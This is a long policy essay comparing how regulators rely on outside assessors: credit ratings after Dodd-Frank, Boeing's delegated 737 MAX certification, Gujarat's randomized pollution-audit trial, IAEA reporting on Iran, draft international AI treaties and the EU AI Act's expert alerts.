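Definitions are the most common replacement for ratings, and the least convincing. One bank regulator explained that an issuer has adequate capacity to repay if its risk of default is low and full repayment is expected, which is nearly circular. The old international capital rules sorted corporate bonds into four levels of risk, but the American version of the new rules has only one, so holding safer bonds doesn't lower a bank's capital requirement. The futures markets regulator deleted one of its references to ratings without replacing it.

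Mollengarden argues that section 939A probably added cost and ambiguity without making anyone much less dependent on ratings. Banks may still consult them if they can justify doing so. The ban also delayed American adoption of international capital standards that used ratings, according to HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule*. Bradshaw (2020) found that regulators still relied substantially on ratings. The SEC was still replacing references to ratings in June 2023, when Commissioner Lizarraga (2023) welcomed a rule that used credit risk models instead.

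State insurance regulators, whom section 939A does not cover, took a more promising approach to mortgage securities. In 2009 and 2010 they hired two investment firms, PIMCO and BlackRock, to model the securities' losses, so issuers could no longer pick the assessor. The regulators chose the economic scenarios, and so decided how bad a downturn insurers should be able to survive. Both firms also manage investments, which creates its own conflict of interest. The regulators kept using ordinary ratings for most other bonds.

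### When the assessor works for the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners but delegates much of the checking to their manufacturers. For the 737 MAX, Boeing employees made many of the findings that the design met federal safety standards. They acted for the FAA under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, but Boeing paid and managed them. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the program, while the FAA office that oversaw the company had a few dozen people.

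The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

The FAA had the legal power to reject any of Boeing's findings, so the program would probably pass the Supreme Court's test for private assessors. But the agency could make little use of that power when it did not know what it was approving. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far as before. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not.

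The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activating by mistake. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The pilot called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing was trying to catch up with a rival Airbus model, and that the investigators concluded this pressure led it to cut costs and protect the production schedule.

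The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. It also found that FAA managers, who are public employees, had overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (quoted in Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020).

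In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and bars company managers from interfering. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

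The disclosure duty addresses what went wrong with MCAS more directly than the rest of the act does, but it still depends on the manufacturer to recognize and report what is critical. The act also left the FAA's representatives on the company payroll. In 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff decisions.

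### The Gujarat experiment

Dodd-Frank also addressed the problem of borrowers choosing and paying their own rating agencies. It required the SEC to create a board that would assign rating work at random, unless the SEC found a better business model. The SEC studied the options and held a roundtable, but Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* reports that it had taken no further action since 2013. By then, researchers had tested a similar idea on polluting factories.

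Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator, which can fine a plant or close it. Under the rules, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the required tests at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not doing all the tests.

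*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. New rules applied to 233 randomly chosen plants in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which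 kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The first two rows of the table cover particulates, a form of air pollution. "Just under the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of the limit.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
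| Re-checked particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors had been inventing readings low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors.

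Plants under the new rules also polluted less. A separate survey six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

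The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Truthful reports changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them, which fits the way it punished violations. It sent closure notices or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of its actions against plants just above the limit.

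### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the re-checks. Duflo and colleagues thought the parts depended on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and plants could keep choosing lenient auditors if assignment were not random.

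The evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and re-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers did not assign it at random. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a re-check at one of their clients, perhaps because they realized they could be re-checked again.

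The results are stronger evidence that some safeguards are not enough on their own. Gujarat already licensed its auditors, required companies to rotate them and threatened to disqualify them, yet they still falsified more than a quarter of their readings. Those measures may be useful alongside re-checks, but a legislature should not expect them to produce honest findings when the assessed company chooses the assessor and nobody repeats the measurements.

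The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

It also tested findings that are unusually easy to check. A second engineer can measure a factory's wastewater two weeks later and expect a similar result, while a rating on a 30-year mortgage security may take years to prove wrong. Paying for accuracy would be much harder with ratings, and an agency could keep earning bonuses until the housing market fell.

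### The case for private assessors

Governments use private assessors partly because they have too few of their own. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and the FAA could not have replaced Boeing's 1,500 people with its existing staff. When Section 939A made regulators give up private ratings, they often wrote vague definitions and left banks to apply them, which also suggests limited capacity. But limited capacity does not justify letting a company choose its own assessor. The Gujarat trial used private auditors throughout and re-checked only a fifth of their readings, for which the regulator needed outside help.

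Pay is a more serious obstacle. Companies can usually outbid the government for specialists. Some of the necessary knowledge also exists only inside the company, so an outsider assigned at random might need months to understand a new airliner's flight controls. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an assessor must spend time learning a client's business. For aircraft, it might make more sense to keep the company's engineers but have the FAA set their pay and repeat a sample of their work.

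A central pool can also pay assessors market rates, as Gujarat's did, and a levy on the industry could fund it. The companies would still bear the cost, but none could withhold a fee because it disliked a finding. The Gujarat trial did not test a levy, because the researchers had raised the money themselves. Congress faces the same choices for AI evaluators, since bills now before it include rules on their payment and conflicts of interest.

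Defenders also say that private assessors are faster, and they probably are. Delegation helped Boeing bring the MAX to market quickly, and the FAA has delegated work on many aircraft that have flown safely. But an honest review of MCAS would have taken far less time than the grounding that followed the second crash. US regulators grounded the MAX for about twenty months, and Boeing lost billions of dollars, Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

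## Nuclear inspection and the draft AI treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept these checks, called safeguards. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Unlike a factory in Gujarat, which could pick its own auditor, a country cannot pick the agency that inspects its uranium, but it may have a seat on the board that decides what the inspectors' findings mean. People who want a treaty on AI have copied much of the IAEA's design.

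### Who finds and who votes

Under the IAEA's 1957 statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a country has not complied, it calls on the country to remedy the non-compliance and reports it to the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Security Council may then impose sanctions, authorize force or do nothing. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, points out that the statute uses the word "shall" for each of these reports, which makes reporting a legal duty.

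The IAEA's statute is meant to keep technical measurement separate from voting. According to the text on the agency's website, staff may not take instructions from any government, although the Director General works under the Board's control. The Board decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting, so an abstention makes a finding slightly easier to reach. Under the 1971 drug treaty, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

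The Board must receive the inspectors' report but may disagree with it, because no clause requires the Board to accept the inspectors' facts, whereas GATT requires its members to accept the IMF's. The Board's obligation is therefore close to a duty to consult. The member countries have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. Findlay counted eight significant cases by 2016, while VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six.

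The agreements that individual countries sign with the agency make reporting to the Security Council even less automatic. They don't use the word "non-compliance", they leave the Board some choice about whether to report a country, and they require the Board to give the country "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. In the cases of Romania and Libya, the Board told the Security Council that it was reporting "for information purposes only", and the Council accordingly took no action.

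### How much is enough for a bomb

Inspectors use a measure called a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear weapon.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Before the attacks of June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The agency said it would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to a statement quoted in JNS's *IAEA board passes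 resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*.

The agency's thresholds involve some judgement. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium, and the agency's threshold of 8 kg allows for losses in manufacturing. Some weapons specialists think a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less. But the agency set the figures decades ago and applies them to every country, so an inspector in Iran doesn't have to decide how much uranium is dangerous.

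A country may hold more than a significant quantity without committing a violation, and may keep tons of plutonium under inspection. The significant quantity defines how large a loss inspectors must be able to notice. For highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, they aim to notice the loss of 25 kg within a month.

### Iran's first case

In 2002 allegations surfaced that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. By November 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General of the IAEA, had enough evidence to report that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The United States pressed the agency to use the word "non-compliance", which Washington expected would send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want a referral yet.

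When ElBaradei consulted the IAEA's lawyers, they concluded that he could choose whether to use the word "non-compliance" and that it meant the same as "breach". He wrote "breaches". According to Findlay, as of 2016 the agency's staff had not used "non-compliance" about Iran or in any later case. The staff still report facts, and only the Board now uses the word that has legal consequences. This spares inspectors from having to take sides, but they can no longer start the process that leads to those consequences by themselves.

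The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, more than two years after ElBaradei's report, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. The delay had some benefit, because Iran suspended enrichment for much of that time while it talked to the Europeans. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions when Iran refused.

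The nuclear deal of 2015 gave the IAEA's findings a far more direct effect. Iran agreed to specified steps, such as putting most of its working centrifuges into storage and shipping out most of its enriched uranium. The Security Council asked the Director General to report once Iran had taken them, and decided in advance that its earlier sanctions resolutions would end "upon receipt" of that report (resolution reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The report arrived in January 2016 and the resolutions ended the same day. Nobody could veto the result, because the governments had already voted on what would happen when the report arrived. They had also given the inspectors a list of physical changes to check, which is much easier than judging whether a nuclear program is peaceful.

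### Fifteen months to send a report

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran resumed enriching uranium to higher levels. Meanwhile, inspectors were trying to explain traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance again, by 19 votes to 3. Eleven countries abstained and two did not vote, according to the German broadcaster DW. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), relies on the Director General's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places. Inspectors could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stock or kept it hidden.

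The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It was not announcing that Iran was building a bomb, since the undeclared program that the inspectors described had ended in the early 2000s. Newspaper readers and some governments may easily take the agency's inability to rule out a diversion to weapons as evidence that one happened.

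The same resolution postponed the report to the Security Council, leaving its "timing and content" for the Board to address later. Iran announced that it would open a new enrichment site. Within a day Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later questioned whether the agency was being used to give political cover for attacks (Tehran Times, *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*). The resolution gave the attackers a new official statement that nobody could vouch for Iran's program, and the inspectors had no say in that use of their work. The vote can hardly have caused the Israeli operation, which must have taken months to plan. Rumours of an attack were already circulating on the day of the vote (UN Geneva, 2025).

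The Board then put off its report several more times. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, calls reporting a "mandatory obligation" and goes on to list the meetings at which the Board deferred it:

- In September 2025 it deferred the report to give Iran time to change course.
- In November 2025 it passed a resolution on Iran but did not send the report. Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections, as Davenport (2025) describes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.
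- In March 2026 it deferred again.
- In June 2026 it restated the finding, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, and said it stood ready to discuss the report's timing (the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)).

On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding, the Board voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Under the 1971 drug treaty's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, the motion would have needed 24 votes and failed.

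The four governments described the deferrals as patience, which had some merit while talks were possible. The statute allowed the deferrals because it sets no deadline for the report, has no default rule and gives nobody the power to enforce the duty to report. If the report had gone to the UN automatically after, say, 90 days, the Board could still have stopped it, but a majority would have had to vote openly for more time.

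According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Security Council is unlikely to act. Russia and China voted against the report in Vienna and can veto Council action. In a joint statement with Iran, they said the referral "lacks a legal basis" and would politicize a technical matter.

The Security Council's earlier sanctions had already returned by another route. Under the 2015 deal, if a participating country complained of serious non-performance, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. Iran, Russia and China say the step was invalid. Governments could trigger this process without any finding by the IAEA.

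While governments argued over the report, the inspectors' knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium got worse. By June 2026 the agency could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. Iran's ambassador said bomb damage had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible".

### A treaty that limits computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its staff have drafted two versions of an international agreement to stop anyone from building it. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The two versions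 share most of their technical rules but differ on who should be in charge.

Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Both versions therefore limit the computation used in training, as a rough stand-in for capability. They measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), as the EU AI Act does.

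| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer's government reports it in advance, and inspectors can monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, when adding training to an existing model | Banned |

The ban would have covered some well-known 2025 models. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

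To make the limits enforceable, governments would move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed. At half that speed, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would take about four years. The same chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so enforcing the lower limit depends more on honest reporting.

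Each limit gives inspectors a number to check, as a significant quantity does for uranium, but there is much less agreement on what the number should be. Other proposed international agreements would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

### What a test result would change

The website version creates an International Superintelligence Agency. Under Article XIII, the agency may require evaluations of any model trained within the training limits. Agency officials carry out the evaluations at agency facilities or on monitored chips, using methods the agency chooses. The results inform decisions about whether to revise the training limits, the size of unmonitored chip clusters, the methods for checking chip use and the boundaries of forbidden research.

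Suppose the agency tests a model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is legal, and finds it alarmingly good at AI research. The result has no automatic effect. The Director-General may propose a lower limit, perhaps 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If waiting would pose a security risk, he may impose the new limit at once, but it lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, the agency's governing committee, approves it. In the website version, the Council spends up to 24 hours looking for consensus, then decides by a majority of those present and voting.

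The evaluation is therefore advisory for the general limit, but the agency has much more power over individual training runs. If its monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause to that run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. The draft does not define "worrisome", so technical staff would decide how much danger is acceptable.

The versions diverge most over who can say no.

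| | Website version | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 countries: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones | The United States and China, with others possible later |
| Usual voting rule | Majority | Consensus |
| Veto | None | Each member, including over the technical body's decisions |
| Approval of a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency, and 30 days' silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, both in writing |
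| Exemptions, for example for medical AI | Two-thirds of the Council | The technical body, subject to veto |

In the website version, ten members make a quorum, so six votes could lower the limit worldwide even if the United States and China both objected. Neither country seems likely to sign that. Scher and colleagues give those two countries control, which is more realistic about power but leaves every other country with less say. A French company would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a mid-sized model.

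The rules also differ on what happens when a developer gets no answer. In the website version, the developer may go ahead after 30 days, though the agency can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice. Under the inspectors' rule, the developer may not train without an answer.

### What a country could contest

Under the website version, governments may appeal to the Director-General or the Executive Council if approval of a run is excessively delayed. They may also raise a concern about how the treaty is working, including another country's suspected violation. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the Council can take up the case, ask the agency's staff for more documents and hold closed technical sessions. If it finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, take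 away chips or call for sanctions.

No article provides a specific appeal against a test result or an order to pause. A government could object under the general complaints clause, but its complaint would go to the Council, which supervises the agency whose work is in question. No outside court can review the decision, whereas an injured worker in Victoria can ask a judge whether a medical panel made a legal error.

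A government that loses a vote on the training limit cannot block the change, although any single country could block an amendment. It can withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment for making more. After it leaves, other countries may still attack its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. The draft calls such attacks "Protective Actions" and says they should be a last resort.

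These clauses would make the agency's findings very hard to escape. The drafters' premise is that a single unauthorized superintelligence could kill everyone, which would make a generous appeals process dangerous. A reader who doubts that premise will see the same clauses as giving a small staff remarkable power over a whole industry.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a less drastic treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which also reviews earlier proposals. Their treaty would let companies train large models as long as government testers remain satisfied.

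Training computation is again the trigger, but crossing the threshold brings scrutiny, not a ban. The outline gives no number for the threshold and leaves the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models in countries such as Britain and Japan, to set it, revise it and decide how to calculate it. They could add other measures if computation proved too crude.

A developer above the threshold faces two sets of audits. The institutes or other public bodies evaluate the model at intervals during its development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check the company's information security and risk management. The institutes may also require the developer to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level.

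The institutes must be convinced that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. If they decide that it does, the countries in the treaty "should ensure its development is paused". The rule would also cover military models. The drafters say the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective.

This is close to an automatic consequence on the scale of binding force, even though the finding includes a choice about how much harm to tolerate. Scholefield and colleagues also report that Britain's institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Their outline deals with this by placing the burden of proof on the developer, so the institutes can remain unconvinced if the tests are inconclusive. That is cautious, but it could block a harmless model only because testing methods are still immature.

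The outline has no voting rule for the network. If the British institute thinks a model is too dangerous and the American one does not, the outline does not settle whether one objection is enough to pause development, whether a majority decides, or whether the developer's home institute prevails. The home institute may prevail by default, since Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may get deep access only to models developed in their own countries. Each institute would then be judging its own country's developers, and the others would have to rely on its findings.

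### A panel that binds nobody

The United Nations has chosen a much weaker instrument. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, member countries committed to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research and write an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. They do not inspect companies or run a licensing system, and governments do not have to accept anything they write.

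A panel like this can still be useful. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who argue that a shared scientific understanding came before progress on climate change and biodiversity, and they see the panel as one promising way to build that understanding for AI. Governments that already agree on what a danger is have less to negotiate. But the United States voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, which makes it seem less likely that Washington will accept a foreign body's findings as binding.

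### Would rivals accept the findings?

The most basic objection to both AI treaties is distrust. Iran insists that it never violated its obligations, despite repeated Board resolutions, and China or the United States would have far more power than Iran to ignore an unwelcome finding. Scher and colleagues answer that neither country should have to rely on the agency. Each would gather its own intelligence, send its own inspectors and keep its veto, while the technical body would share what it learned about declared training runs.

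Having inspectors answer to their own governments would probably reassure both sides, but it weakens the finding. The draft does not require inspectors to give reasons, so one who answers to Washington can refuse to approve a Chinese training run because the data look suspicious or because trade talks went badly that week. China could retaliate against an American run the next day. The threat of retaliation may keep both sides reasonable, as it sometimes has in arms control, but approval would then depend more on constant negotiation than on an independent determination.

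Access also exposes secrets, because inspectors would see a company's training code and data, which competitors would pay a great deal for and armies might want too. Under the website version, the agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, and no country could examine another's models without the owner's permission. The Director-General could still release details to reduce the risk of human extinction. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, staff would work under supervision, a log would record what they looked at, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building.

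But the two replies conflict. Scher and colleagues would ease distrust by sharing information about training runs with the American and Chinese governments, the two governments from which companies most want to keep it. They acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information but think the danger from superintelligence is worse. Scholefield and colleagues would restrict the most intrusive tests to public bodies, and the research they review suggests security clearances. Clearances may work domestically, but an American clearance will not reassure a Chinese company.

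The Iranian case supports the objection that votes will stall. The IAEA's Board took fifteen months to send a report it was legally required to send, even though it needed only a majority. Both MIRI versions let the Director-General tighten a limit for 30 days before anyone votes, and Scher and colleagues add that a small council can move faster than a large one. The emergency power would deal well with a sudden discovery, but on lasting changes, a council of two members with vetoes could deadlock more easily than the IAEA's board of 35.

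Deadlock would also favor the looser rule. When an emergency limit lapses, the old one returns, and by then it may allow more capable models than it did when it was set. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a run at the 10^24 limit could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The draft's bans on research are meant to prevent this, but they would be harder to enforce than limits on chips. If the limit instead tightened on a fixed schedule unless the council voted to keep it unchanged, those who wanted the looser limit would have to win agreement, much as the 2015 deal required of those who wanted to keep sanctions on Iran lifted.

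For the worst cases, the website version requires no prior vote. A country with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence may sabotage or bomb the facilities, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterward. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the agency certifies that the dangerous work has ended. In Iran, the attacks came before the Security Council had received the Board's finding, and more than a year later the inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites, so they could not certify anything there.

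## The EU AI Act: expert alerts and the Commission's decision

The treaties that would let inspectors halt AI training are still drafts, but the European Union already has a law that lets outside scientists formally warn about a particular model. The AI Act of 2024 leaves the decision on how to respond to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and most of the work to the Commission's AI Office. A panel of up to 60 experts may send the office a warning called a qualified alert. The office must deal with the alert within two weeks, a deadline the IAEA's Board never had, but it may close the case without taking action.

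### How a model enters the strictest class

The Act's heaviest duties for developers apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

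A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue at the same time that the model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. Article 52 puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

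Some dangerous models will fall below the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with only 6 × 10^24 operations, and it can break into networks as well as the leading models can. The presumption does not apply, but the Commission can still designate the model, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. Such cases should become more common as developers learn to get the same capability from less computation. The Commission can also change the threshold.

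Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, how independently it can act and how many people use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The annex gives these criteria no weights, so two careful officials could disagree about the same model. Adding up training operations leaves much less room for disagreement, although developers can argue about what to include in the total.

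Designation leaves a model on the market but obliges its developer to evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. After six months the developer may ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation.

### Who sits on the panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The European Commission appoints the members for renewable two-year terms after an open call. At least four-fifths must come from EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries should have at least one member if it has a qualified applicant, and none may have more than three.

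Zenner (2025), a parliamentary adviser, was concerned about the quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* and doubted that a country as small as Malta or Cyprus would always have a suitable expert on the most advanced models. The Commission appointed the full 60 members in June 2026, with every EU country represented. Its list of members shows eleven from outside the quota countries, one below the maximum, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

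Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, if that could affect their independence. They must also publish declarations of interest. The contract rule is hard to apply because outside groups usually test unreleased models by agreement with the developer. A strict reading would exclude some of the people who know most about testing these models, while a loose reading would allow the panel to assess companies that are its members' clients.

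The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no general power to dismiss members for their views. This protects members better than Kennedy's preventive services panel was protected, but the protection is still modest because terms are short and the Commission decides whom to reappoint. The AI Office also helps to run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

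### What happens to an alert

Under Article 90, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It needs a majority of all members, which is 31 if the panel is full, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The regulation allows the panel to change this by adopting rules that treat silence as consent.

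The panel may struggle to collect evidence for an alert. A member who wants documents from a developer needs the backing of a third of the panel and must then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. If the office agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the member leading the task and two colleagues may see them. Most of the panel could therefore vote on an alert without reading the confidential evidence. The Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid.

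The AI Office must evaluate each alert and decide whether to use the Commission's powers against the developer. Before using them, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member countries. If it decides against action, it closes the alert. The two-week deadline runs only from the day the alert is complete, and the office can keep it incomplete by asking for more information. The regulation sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

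The AI Office must give reasons when it turns down the panel's request for documents or refuses to lend the panel's experts to a national regulator. The regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, although that is the refusal the public would most want explained. An alert is therefore slightly more binding than advice, because the office must answer it, but less binding than a duty to comply or explain.

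### From questions to withdrawal

The Commission can act with or without an alert. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer. If that material is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the Board. The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert.

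The Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation, and can require access to the model and its source code. A panel member who takes on this work must give up any panel task that the work might compromise. This should usually prevent a member who wrote an alert from also working on the evaluation that follows, though the Commission decides whether there is a conflict.

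Under Article 93, the Commission may then request measures, and a developer that ignores a request faces a fine. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article does not attach that condition to the harsher step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which need only be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal anyway, since EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

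An evaluation therefore works a little like the American health secretary's recommendation on a new drug. The Commission cannot impose the safeguards without an adverse finding, but it does not have to act on one. Unlike the American decision-maker, the Commission runs the evaluation itself or chooses who does.

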